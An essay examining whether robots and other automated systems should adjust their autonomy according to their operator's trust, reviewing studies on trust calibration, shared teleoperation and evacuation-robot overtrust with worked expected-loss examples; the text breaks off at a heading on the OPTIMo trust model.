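# Whether Operator Trust Should Decide How Control Is Shared Between Human and Machine

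## Five signals for deciding who is in control

Control allocation is the decision about whether a human or a machine performs a task, or how much each contributes. Autopilots, remotely driven robots, driver-assistance systems and software agents all require this decision, and many require it repeatedly during a task. Some machines use trust gating, which means they estimate how far their operator trusts them, take on more when the estimate is high, and hand control back when it is low. Whether trust is the right signal depends on what trust is and what other signals a machine could use.

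A tracked robot, for example, is inspecting a service tunnel under a chemical plant while an operator watches through its cameras from a control room. The robot has steered itself for two hundred metres without trouble. Then the floor turns wet, the laser rangefinder starts returning scattered readings, and a valve assembly juts into the passage. The robot can carry on alone, or stop and return the steering to the operator. Its software needs a rule for choosing between these options, based on something it can measure.

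### Trust and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* defines trust as the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve the operator's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Much research on robots uses this definition. Reliance is what the operator then does, such as letting the machine act or following its advice.

Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying itself. Lee and See resist these definitions because other things affect whether an attitude leads to an act. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still steer by hand because there is no time to switch it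 on. The tunnel operator might distrust the robot but leave it driving because a second robot needs her attention. Trust is therefore a latent state, meaning that a machine can't observe it directly and has to infer it from behaviour or from what the operator reports. If the machine treats every grab of the joystick as a loss of trust, it will sometimes be wrong, because operators also take over for reasons of workload.

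Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the machine's reliability. Poor calibration tends to lead to over-reliance or under-use. Over-reliance means relying on the machine where it is likely to fail or where the human would do better, and under-use means declining to use it where it would do better. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these misuse and disuse, and the older literature mostly uses those terms. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to step in as it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, note that operators often do both. A designer therefore cannot fix the problem by only raising or only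 lowering trust, and Lee and See advise: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

### What else the robot could measure

Trust is one possible signal. Another is comparative competence, meaning how well the robot would get past this valve compared with the available human, who may be a veteran or a trainee in her second week. Situational reliability is narrower, covering only the robot's own record in conditions like these, with a wet floor and an unreliable rangefinder, regardless of who might take over.

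The software could also look at the operator's workload or fatigue. *What to Automate*, a 2013 text, gives the usual reasoning, which is that designers often move part of the work to a machine when a complex system demands more mental resources than a person has. Its example is a nuclear power plant, where operators watch many gauges but an alarm goes off automatically when certain events occur. The operators then use the gauges to work out what has happened. The last signal is the stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake would do. Rupturing an acid line, for example, is much more serious than scraping a wall.

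In practice these signals overlap. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) surveys how robots estimate trust, and one of the models it describes takes the human's muscle fatigue and workload as inputs. A robot that uses this estimate to set its level of autonomy is partly responding to fatigue, even though the estimate is labeled trust.

### Who applies the signal

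It also matters who acts on the signal, and discussions of trust often confuse three arrangements. The operator may switch the automation on and off herself, so that her trust affects control through her own choices. The machine may infer her trust and act on the inference, which is trust gating. Or a designer may set a rule in advance that doesn't depend on anyone's trust, for example that the robot returns control whenever the rangefinder's error passes a fixed limit.

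Evidence about one arrangement for sharing control does not necessarily apply to another. The finding that people use machines they trust describes what operators do when they choose who is in control. It does not establish whether a machine making that choice should also base it on the operator's trust.

Each arrangement also has its own risks. Operators who choose can run out of time, so some researchers, including Lee and See, propose giving automation final authority over certain time-critical decisions. Designers who set rules can commit what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse: they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator whatever work remains. Trust gating can also fail because the estimate of trust is wrong. OPTIMo, one of the better-known estimators, keeps a probability distribution over the human's level of trust and updates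 it from the robot's task performance, its failures and the human's interventions. But Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that researchers have built most such models for one kind of robot or one form of interaction, so nobody can compare the models or judge their accuracy on a common scale.

### A benchmark: expected loss

To judge any of these signals one needs a standard that doesn't already assume the answer. A simple one is to give the task to whichever party has the lower expected loss, where expected loss is the probability of an error times the cost of that error. The machine should keep control when

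$$p_M \times c_M < p_H \times c_H$$

Here $p_M$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities that the machine and the human will get this task wrong in this situation, and $c_M$ and $c_H$ measure how bad a mistake by each would be.

Four of the five signals clearly fit into this formula. Comparative competence is the comparison of $p_H$ and $p_M$. Situational reliability is how $p_M$ changes with conditions. Workload and fatigue mainly affect $p_H$, and the stakes are the costs. Trust has no term of its own. It is at best the operator's estimate of the machine's reliability, and even a perfect estimate would leave the human's side of the inequality unknown.

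An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. The robot encounters the dry, clear tunnel (situation A) and the wet, obstructed one (situation B) equally often. The example assumes that errors are equally harmful whoever makes them and that handing over control carries no penalty.

| | Robot succeeds | Human succeeds | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 95% | 90% | Robot |
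| Situation B | 60% | 85% | Human |

Sending A to the robot and B to the human gives a success rate of 90%, compared with 77.5% for the robot alone and 87.5% for the human alone.

Suppose the operator has a single level of trust in the robot, and it is perfectly calibrated on average. She thinks the robot succeeds 77.5% of the time, and it does. A machine that compares this one number with a threshold will still do the same thing in both situations. If 77.5% clears the threshold, the robot always drives, and the pair's success rate is 12.5 percentage points below the 90% they would reach by choosing the driver to suit each situation. If it doesn't, the human always drives, and their success rate is 2.5 points below 90%.

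Lee and See have terms for what is missing. Besides calibration, they ask for resolution and two kinds of specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to a particular function, such as steering rather than reading gauges, and temporal specificity means that it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If an operator's trust stood at 95% in the dry stretch and fell to 60% at the first puddle, the gate could distinguish A from B. So the example counts against using a single level of trust, and a defender of trust gating can fairly reply that trust with better resolution and specificity would work better.

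This holds only up to a point. In another situation, C, steam fills the tunnel. The robot succeeds 55% of the time, and the human, who has to see through fogged cameras, 40%. The robot should keep control in C and give it up in B, even though it is less reliable in C. A gate that lets the robot drive whenever trust is high enough must either let it drive in both situations, send both to the human, or give the robot B and the human C, which is the reverse of what it should do. This happens even if the operator's trust exactly matches the robot's reliability in every situation, because the missing information is about her own performance. For the same reason, an operator with calibrated trust can still over-rely on the robot by leaving it work that she would do better.

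The remaining signals can change who should be in control in ways that the operator's trust may not reflect. If she is eleven hours into her shift and her success rate in situation B has dropped from 85% to 55%, the robot should stay in control, since it succeeds 60% of the time. If a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, higher stakes make a wrong allocation worse but don't change which allocation is wrong. They can change it when one party's mistakes are worse than the other's. In situation A the robot errs half as often as the human, so the human should take over once a robot's error is more than twice as bad as hers. Such a difference is plausible because a person who clips a pipe will usually notice and stop, whereas a robot with a faulty sensor may keep pushing.

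### What operators do when they choose

In the classic experiments on trust and allocation, people ran a simulated pasteurization plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of them. Operators divided the work between manual and automatic control, and rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence, meaning their belief that they could do the job by hand. Lee then predicted how operators used the three automatic controllers from their trust, self-confidence and individual bias, using a time-series model, in which earlier values help to predict later ones. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, reported in 1994 that operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence lean towards the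 machine.

This looks much like the benchmark, with the operator's two estimates replacing the two true probabilities. It is also the best evidence that trust is only one of the two things being compared.

The estimates can be poor. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though it was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a dissertation on when people switch automation on, points to a small body of research in which neither the machine's accuracy nor the difficulty of the task affected that choice, while trust combined with self-confidence did. If that holds up, operators' choices depend on their impressions, and only loosely on the facts those impressions are supposed to reflect.

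Trust also lags behind changes in a machine's performance. In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as roughly exponential, largest at once and smaller in later trials. The operator would therefore still have most of the trust gained on the dry floor when the tunnel robot reached the wet one. The opposite problem arises after a bad start, because an operator who distrusts a controller doesn't use it and so never sees it improve. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can thus lead one person to fully automatic control and another to fully manual, and a machine that adjusts its own autonomy to trust may amplify the error.

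Trust has some merits as a signal. Operators seldom have a table of success rates, and neither does a new robot in a tunnel it has never entered. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex to understand fully. An operator's unease may also reflect information the software lacks, such as an odd motor noise or a remembered leak. Trust can be specific to one part of a system, too. In studies Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

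Recent evidence on trust at the level of single cases is less encouraging. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 skin-lesion images each, with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the image regions behind it. They varied what people learned about the system beforehand, then compared ratings of trust with the system's actual performance on those cases. Only disclosing the system's limitations reliably affected case-by-case calibration. That disclosure showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the system's output a great deal. Calibration did not improve as people saw more images. The participants were members of the public who were not told the true diagnoses, so they had little feedback to correct themselves by, unlike an operator who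 can see a robot hit a wall.

Trust is also hard to measure. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to give meaning to scores on a standard nine-item questionnaire by also asking people to pick one of seven phrases, from complete trust to complete distrust. In a study of 711 people about police facial recognition, scores differed significantly across all seven phrases. In a study of 227 people about paying by facial recognition, they did not. The researchers had to merge the phrases into four groups before the scores separated in both studies. Participants had only watched a short video, so the scores reflect a general willingness to trust a technology before using it. Still, a gate with ten levels of autonomy would need finer distinctions than this questionnaire could reliably make. Beltrão and colleagues also treat the top answer, complete trust, as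 a possible warning sign.

Lee's fourth experiment gives a reason to take that warning seriously when the machine controls its own autonomy. Operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. If distrust brings closer monitoring, high trust may mean that nobody catches the next error early, so the error does more harm. Where the operator's monitoring limits the harm from errors, a high trust reading is therefore a reason for the machine to be more cautious, but a trust gate makes it less cautious.

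### Doubts about calibration as the goal

All of this assumes that well-calibrated trust is worth having. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think researchers apply that idea too broadly. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but distance wasn't what mattered most.

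Benk and Sokol argue that calibration assumes someone can check whether the machine was right, that the standard for being right doesn't change, and that the goals and options are all known beforehand. An AI adviser can violate the second assumption by changing what its user wants. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for "small-world" problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known, but object to it for "large-world" problems such as the hiker's, where they are not. They concede that their alternative, judging a decision by the process behind it, also has a problem, since most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

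The objection also applies to the expected-loss benchmark, because there is no probability of error until somebody has defined what counts as an error. Benk and Sokol make much the same point against attempts to base reliance on decision theory. The problem is modest for the tunnel robot, which either gets past the valve without damage or doesn't, but larger for a software agent told to tidy up a company's code. It doesn't favour trust over the other signals, though, because a trust gate also requires somebody to have decided what the machine is trusted to do.

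The criticism does apply to the assumption that there are only two options. Delegating to a tool is one strategy among several, and the hiker could have waited for the fog to clear or asked someone more experienced. The robot could back up two metres and scan again, or creep forward at a tenth of its speed. A rule that compares only the robot with the operator leaves out these options unless the designer adds each one as a candidate with its own expected loss.

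## Teleoperated robots that gain autonomy as operator trust rises

Many teleoperated robots, which a person drives from a distance, combine the operator's commands with their own, so human and robot hold control at the same time. A trust gate can change the proportions while the robot moves. *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems* (Saeidi, Wagner and Wang, 2017) describes a system of this type. The operator steers with a haptic device, a motorised handle that can push back against her hand, while the robot's software generates its own commands.

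### Blending commands by computed trust

The usual way to mix two streams of commands is a weighted average. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, write it as

$$u = \gamma u_r + (1-\gamma)u_h$$

where $u_r$ is the robot's command, $u_h$ is the human's, and $\gamma$ is the robot's level of autonomy, from 0 (the human has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Saeidi and colleagues scale the manual and autonomous commands by a function of trust. In the simplest version of that idea, $\gamma$ rises as a trust value $T$ rises.

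The weight matters most when the two commands differ. Suppose the tunnel robot's plan is to drive straight on, and the operator wants it 10 centimetres further left to clear a cable. She has to command a shift of 12.5 centimetres at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 50 centimetres at $\gamma = 0.8$. A robot with more autonomy therefore responds less to corrections, and she may not realise how much less until she needs to make one.

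The trust value comes from a formula. Wang (2018), in *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems*, lists the system among time-series trust models, in which current trust depends on its own earlier values and on new evidence. A basic model of this family is

$$T_k = aT_{k-1} + bP_k - cF_k$$

where $P_k$ is the robot's performance at step $k$, $F_k$ is the size of any fault, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each term counts. The first term gives the model a memory. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2, and the robot's performance drops from 0.9 to 0.5 without an outright fault, the trust value has only come down to 0.63 five steps later. A gate built on this model would lag behind the robot's performance, much as people's trust did in Lee's experiments.

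Software can estimate an operator's trust without relying on her own report. Wang (2017) argues in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* that operators who misjudge how much to trust a robot give it too much or too little autonomy, which lowers performance and raises their own workload. Wang proposes an automated aid that relies on an "objective" computed measure of trust. A related model from the same group uses human performance, robot performance and faults as inputs.

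This makes the word "trust" ambiguous. A number that software computes from the robot's recent successes and faults mostly measures situational reliability, and one that also includes the human's performance comes close to measuring comparative competence. If a gate using such a number does well, much of its success is due to the performance measurements, so the result would be weak evidence for a gate that follows the operator's own attitude, whether or not that attitude is accurate.

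Saeidi and colleagues also compute a value for the robot's trust in the operator. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, describe robots' trust in people as less explored. In terms of the expected-loss benchmark, this value is the closest the system has to an estimate of the operator's chance of error. But it sets how strongly the handle assists her, and so how much physical effort she spends, while the mix of commands depends on the value computed for her trust in the robot.

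Changing these weights during operation creates a stability problem. The handle and the robot exchange forces and velocities over a link with delays, and Wang identifies both trust functions as possible sources of instability. Saeidi and colleagues address this through passivity, the property of a system that never puts out more energy than it takes in. Passive systems are stable, and connecting passive parts produces a passive whole, so an engineer can make the handle, the link and the robot passive one at a time. This guarantees stability in the physical loop between hand and robot, but not in the slower loop in which trust and autonomy change each other.

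In an experiment with 30 people, task performance was 12.8% higher and operator workload 10.7% lower under this method than under manual allocation, where operators adjusted the robot's autonomy themselves. Participants were also more satisfied with the method than with manual or "optimal" allocation, and trusted it 10.1% more than the optimal one.

Manual allocation is a weak baseline because the operator must also decide when to switch control. *Evaluating variable autonomy for a teleoperated navigation task* compared human-initiated with robot-initiated switching. Robot-initiated switching made the task more efficient, but there was a trade-off between efficiency and situational awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening around the robot. Some of the 12.8% may likewise come from relieving the operator of this decision, whatever signal the machine uses to make it.

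The optimal allocation is a stronger baseline, but the trust-based method's main advantages over it are in satisfaction and trust, and people can prefer a method that performs no better. An allocation is also optimal only for a given objective. Unless that objective was the combined error rate of the operator and robot in the conditions at hand, the comparison did not test a competence-based rule.

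### Inferring trust from messages

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, try to track the operator's actual attitude, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable. Their approach is meant for teams whose members are far apart, where the software can't monitor the operator's face or skin conductance and has only the messages she and the robots exchange.

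They define a robot's autonomy level as

$$L = 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the robot follows an instruction that conflicts with its own plan. At an autonomy level of 0.9, it follows such an instruction one time in ten. Nothing is averaged here: the robot either goes where the operator sends it or replies that it has another priority.

To estimate trust, Li and Zhang use relational event modelling, which treats each message as an event with a sender, a receiver, a type and a time. The rate at which a given kind of message occurs is

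$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \exp\left(\sum_p \theta_p S_p\right)$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is a base rate, and the $S_p$ are features of the situation, such as how often this sender has sent this kind of message before, whether the sender is the human, and how much the human trusts the robot. The weights $\theta_p$ measure how much each feature matters.

In practice rounds, each participant worked with one robot at an autonomy level of 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each on a ten-point scale. Li and Zhang fitted the model's weights to these ratings and messages. During the main task, the software used the model to infer trust from the messages, applying Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over trust after each batch.

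As a simplified example of the update, suppose trust is either low or high, with equal odds at the start, and requests for a status report make up 60% of a distrustful operator's messages but 20% of a trusting operator's. Three such requests in a row are 27 times as likely under low trust, so the probability of low trust rises from 50% to 96%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed link between messages and trust, and an operator might also ask three times because she has lost track of which robot is where.

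For safety-critical work, Li and Zhang suggest using a pessimistic estimate from the trust distribution instead of its average. This guards against overestimating the operator's trust, but it doesn't necessarily prevent accidents, because a lower estimate gives the robot less autonomy, which is safer only where the human makes better decisions than the robot.

In Li and Zhang's experiment, sixteen students played a simulated rescue game in which a human and two robots searched earthquake-damaged buildings for victims. One building had a gas leak that could cause an explosion, and only the robots could sense where the gas was and how dense it was. Each student played under two conditions. In the baseline, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level, which Li and Zhang set from the trust the student had reported after practice. In the other condition, the robots matched their autonomy to the student's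 inferred trust while the relationship was stable, and added "trust repair" when trust was low or had just been damaged. To repair trust, a robot might explain its decision, ask for confirmation before overriding an instruction, or report its estimate of the danger.

With the second method, teams finished without an explosion almost every time, significantly more often than in the baseline, and the students sent fewer commands. Completion times did not differ significantly, though Li and Zhang timed only the successful runs. All 16 students preferred the new method, but two still thought a manual override was necessary.

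The method changed two things at once, which makes it hard to credit trust gating. When a robot explains why it is heading for another building, it also tells the operator about a leak she can't sense, which helps her give better instructions regardless of the gating. Separating the two effects would require a group that received the explanations while the robots' autonomy stayed fixed. Students also tended to start with little trust in the robots, so the baseline robots probably spent much of the game deferring to people who couldn't detect the main hazard.

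A rule based on competence would be easy to write for this game. The robots would decide when the leak takes priority, because only they can measure the gas. Li and Zhang did not test such a rule, so nobody knows how much of the improvement it would have produced without estimating trust.

### Gradual autonomy compared with a switch

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) also uses computed trust, but it adjusts the robot's degree of automation using both the operator's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the operator. The method combines several trust factors with a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a hidden quantity and corrects the prediction against noisy measurements. The controller plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again. Changing the weights in that plan changes how automated the robot is from moment to moment.

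Twenty people tried the system in a semi-autonomous navigation task. Workload was 14.3% lower and usability 9.9% higher than with binary switching, where control passes entirely to one side or the other. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because binary switching is abrupt and also ignores trust. A gradual blend based on something else, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, might have done just as well.

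| System | What sets autonomy | Compared with | Reported gains | Competence-based rule tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeidi and colleagues | Computed human-to-robot trust | Manual allocation and an "optimal" allocation | 12.8% better performance and 10.7% lower workload than manual; 10.1% more trusted than optimal | Only if the optimal allocation was one |
| Li and Zhang | Trust inferred from messages, plus trust repair | Fixed autonomy based on reported trust | Higher success rate, fewer commands | No |
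| *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* | Computed trust in both directions | Binary switching | 14.3% lower workload, 9.9% better usability | None reported |

Trust is a better basis for assigning control when the choice is between robots. Wang describes a multi-robot system that makes the robot with the highest trust value the leader. Every candidate has a trust value, so the software can compare them directly. It can't compare a robot with its operator this way unless it rates the operator too.

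### How a gate can amplify misplaced trust

None of these experiments isolates what happens when the operator's trust is wrong. Some invented numbers show the danger.

Suppose a robot fails on 40% of its tasks. Its operator trusts it too much, but it has to stop at checkpoints for her approval, where she catches half of its failures, so 20% of all tasks fail unnoticed. If a trust gate then removes checkpoints because her trust is high, she catches only a fifth of the failures, and uncaught failures rise to 32% of tasks, although the robot is no worse than before.

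Distrust can do similar damage. Suppose instead that the robot succeeds on 95% of tasks and the operator on 85%, but she distrusts it and gives it only 40% of the work. Together they succeed on

$$0.40 \times 95\% + 0.60 \times 85\% = 89\%$$

of tasks. A trust gate responds to her distrust by cutting the robot's share to 10%, and the figure becomes

$$0.10 \times 95\% + 0.90 \times 85\% = 86\%$$

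If the robot did everything, they would succeed 95% of the time. Her distrust had already lowered that rate by six percentage points, and the gate lowers it by three more. In both examples her trust affects the result twice, through what she does and through what the gate does in response.

This effect occurs only if the operator's trust stays wrong for long enough to matter and the gate responds to it without checking the robot's actual record. The first example also assumes that greater autonomy removes chances to catch errors, and that she doesn't compensate by watching more closely at the remaining checkpoints. The second assumes that all the tasks are alike and that her success rate holds steady as her share grows. The loss would be larger than three points if the extra work tired her, and smaller if the robot kept the tasks she is worst at.

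The same gate can help when her trust is accurate. If the success rates were swapped, so that she succeeded on 95% of tasks and the robot on 85%, her distrust would be justified, and cutting the robot's share from 40% to 10% would raise their joint success from 91% to 94%. If the robot in the first example failed on only 2% of tasks, removing the checkpoints would raise uncaught failures from 1% to 1.6%, which may be acceptable given the time saved. The gate magnifies the effects of the operator's opinion, so whether it helps depends on how often that opinion is right.

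An analysis of a simulated search-and-rescue experiment suggests that operator over-trust is a realistic worry. In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues found that operators took manual control when they lost trust in the automatic planner directing their robots. Operators who rarely took control performed worst, while those who took it most often reported the highest workload and performed no better than those who intervened moderately.

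A system designed to treat rare takeovers as a sign of high trust would have given even more automation to the worst performers and even more manual work to the operators with the heaviest workloads. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and some operators may have rarely taken over from the planner because they were struggling to keep up.

Li and Zhang accept half of the argument. They warn that simply matching autonomy to low trust can waste a robot's abilities and add to the human's workload, so their robots try to raise trust first. Other designs go further and plan a robot's actions around their likely effect on trust. Raising trust suits a game in which the robots have the crucial information. But if a robot fails on 40% of its tasks, successfully repairing trust leads a sensibly wary operator to trust it too much, like the operator in the first example.

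### When trust follows performance

The best defense of trust gating is that operators' trust isn't arbitrary. *Trust-aware control in proximate human-robot teaming* reports that people consistently trust reliable, predictable robots more. If so, a trust gate will tend to give more autonomy to more reliable robots, and the two examples of misplaced trust will be exceptions. The paper also notes that robots with polite personalities can win trust even when they are unreliable, which would be a problem for a trust gate on any robot that talks.

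Pan and colleagues offer evidence from an experiment with 24 people. Participants used a handheld controller and a screen to control a robotic arm in the next room, and tried to keep its tip on a target that moved along a curved path for ten seconds. At the same time, they tapped a rhythm from memory, which was meant to measure how much mental capacity the main task left them. The analysis compared rounds in which the robot's share of the command, $\gamma$, was 0.2 with rounds in which it was 0.8.

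Trust in the robot was higher when the tracking error was smaller ($r = -.563$), and error accounted for roughly a third of the variation in trust ($r^2 \approx 0.32$). That is a substantial relationship for a questionnaire about an attitude, and it fits the claim that people respond to how well the task is going.

However, the correlation appears to pool two observations per person, one from each autonomy level. The average error was 2.16 centimetres at the low level and 0.83 at the high level, where trust was clearly higher. These differences between levels could produce much of the correlation by themselves, so it would not show that people with smaller errors trusted the robot more at a given level of autonomy.

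The robot's own command was the correct target position in every round, so its competence never changed, but the amount of human error that reached the arm did. When $\gamma$ was 0.2, four-fifths of the command came from the participant's hand, so the participant caused most of the arm's wandering. Yet people trusted the robot less in those rounds. Their trust followed the joint result, which is a poor guide to what the robot could do alone.

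Pan and colleagues interpret the correlation as showing that participants trusted the robot less when they struggled to track the path. A trust gate would have made this worse by giving participants more control just when they most needed the robot's help. A gate that compared both streams of commands with the target would have given the robot more control instead.

Pan and colleagues caution that the higher ratings might reflect comfort with good performance more than trust itself, because they built the robot to be highly accurate. Their workload findings were mixed. Participants reported a lower mental load at the higher level of autonomy, but neither their tapping errors nor their pupil measurements changed clearly. Pan and colleagues also found no clear interaction between workload and autonomy in their effect on trust, and they conclude that a system that varies its autonomy should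 treat trust and workload as distinct factors.

The finding that higher autonomy itself raised trust causes a further difficulty. In a trust gate, autonomy depends on trust, so if trust also depends on autonomy, each pushes the other up. A simple linear version is

$$T = s + m\gamma, \qquad \gamma = gT$$

where $s$ is the trust the operator would have if the robot had no autonomy, $m$ is how much autonomy raises trust, and $g$ is how strongly the gate responds. Substituting one equation into the other gives

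$$T = \frac{s}{1 - mg}$$

as long as $mg$ is below 1. If $mg$ is 0.5, two operators whose starting trust differs by 0.1 end up 0.2 apart. If it is 0.9, they end up 1.0 apart, the full width of a scale from 0 to 1. The robot could be identical in both cases, and so could the operators' skill.

With a bad robot, the loop might correct itself. More autonomy would lead to more mistakes, which would lower trust, and the gate would then take autonomy away again. But this works only if the operator notices the mistakes and blames the robot for them, and removing checkpoints as trust rises gives her fewer chances to notice them. The experiment by Pan and colleagues can't show how strong the correction would be, because the robot's commands were always right and participants could see the path and the target throughout. Pan and colleagues recommend that future studies use robots that make errors.

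## Evacuation robots and the problem of reading trust from behaviour

Inferring trust from behaviour works only if people who rely on a machine usually trust it. Experiments with evacuation robots, which guide people out of a building during a fire, give reason to doubt this, because participants followed a robot minutes after watching it fail.

### Following a robot that had just failed

Paul Robinette and four colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments and reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Participants first followed a robot to a conference room, with no emergency under way. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher. For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot led the way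 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it entered the right one.

Participants then filled in a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and white arms for pointing. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

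The group was small, but chance is a poor explanation for all thirteen people following a robot they had just seen fail. If only 79% of people would follow such a robot, all thirteen would do so less than one time in twenty.

The researchers then tried other kinds of failure on a smaller number of people. For several participants, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that, of the 42 participants across all the experiments, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have followed it too. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency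 itself, and even then some went where it pointed.

### Explanations other than trust

One reading is that these people did trust the robot. Alan Wagner, who worked on the experiment, thinks people believe robots know more than they do and never make mistakes. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, also suggest that people may assume a robot has knowledge. If so, following the robot was a fair sign of trust, but the trust was badly calibrated.

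But the researchers also suspect that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. People may obey an authority they don't trust. Someone may follow a fire warden she considers incompetent because the warden is in charge and arguing takes time. A later paper, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), treats the robot's authority as an open question and examines whether people follow the robot or the crowd.

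Participants may also have felt safe. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the research team had told them it was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Anyone who suspected that the smoke was fake had an easy reason to keep following the robot, since that was what they had come to do. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires having something to lose, so for these people following the robot would have involved little trust.

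Or perhaps participants thought the earlier failure was irrelevant. The robot had failed to find a meeting room, but it was labelled as an emergency guide, so a participant could reasonably have expected it to know the exits. Errors during the emergency did raise doubts, which fits this explanation but fits the others nearly as well.

*Piggybacking Robots* (2017), which tested whether a robot could get past the security of a university dormitory, offers a clearer case of help without trust. Seven of the eight people who identified the robot as a bomb threat still helped it. The paper calls this overtrust, an unfounded belief that the robot carries no risk, but people who had thought of a bomb can't have held that belief very firmly. Politeness or curiosity seems at least as likely an explanation, though eight people are too few to say much more.

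### Failure in a virtual maze

In other experiments a single failure did drive people away. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. Some robots went straight to the exit, some wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, and some led people to the wrong corner and stopped. A robot that failed in the first round failed the same way in the second, but participants didn't know it would.

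The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. In one, participants could lose a bonus of up to a dollar a round if they were slow. In the other, they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. After each round, participants said whether they had trusted the robot when they made their choice, and they could also answer that trust had played no part.

In both versions, reported trust fell by 53% after the robot failed, but use of the robot fell by 30% in the bonus version and 50% in the emergency version. The counts below cover the people who used a robot in the first round and saw it fail.

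| Second round, after a failure | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Used it and reported trusting it | 22 | 21 |
| Used it without reporting trust | 20 | 10 |

An estimator that treated every choice to use a failed robot as trust would have been wrong about nearly half of these users in the bonus version and about a third in the emergency version. In their comments, people who used the robot without reporting trust most often gave curiosity as their reason. Others said that it had done better than they would have alone, which compares the robot's competence with their own. The bonus also mattered less than the researchers had intended, since only about half of the participants ranked money as their main motive, and the rest divided evenly between time and fun.

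Some people had not noticed the failure. In pilot runs, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the exit. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and didn't understand that it was stuck. So if someone keeps using a robot after it fails, that doesn't show that they saw the failure and forgave it.

It is not clear why use of the robot fell by half in the virtual emergency but not at all in the smoke-filled hallway. If people in the hallway had been only as likely to follow the robot as those in the virtual emergency (about 52%), the chance of all thirteen following it would have been roughly one in 5,000. Urgency alone doesn't explain the difference well, because the maze also had a countdown and several participants wrote that they felt real pressure to get out. In the first round, before anyone had seen the robot perform,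 fewer people chose it in the emergency version (70%) than in the bonus version (85%), and many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine.

Two differences in design seem more important to me than they look at first, or at least more testable.

The maze robot failed at the same job participants then had to trust it with, while the physical robot first failed on an errand. Maze participants also learned from the instructions that about half of people without a robot survived and that people with a bad robot typically did not, a comparison that participants in the hallway didn't have.

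### How OPTIMo infers trust

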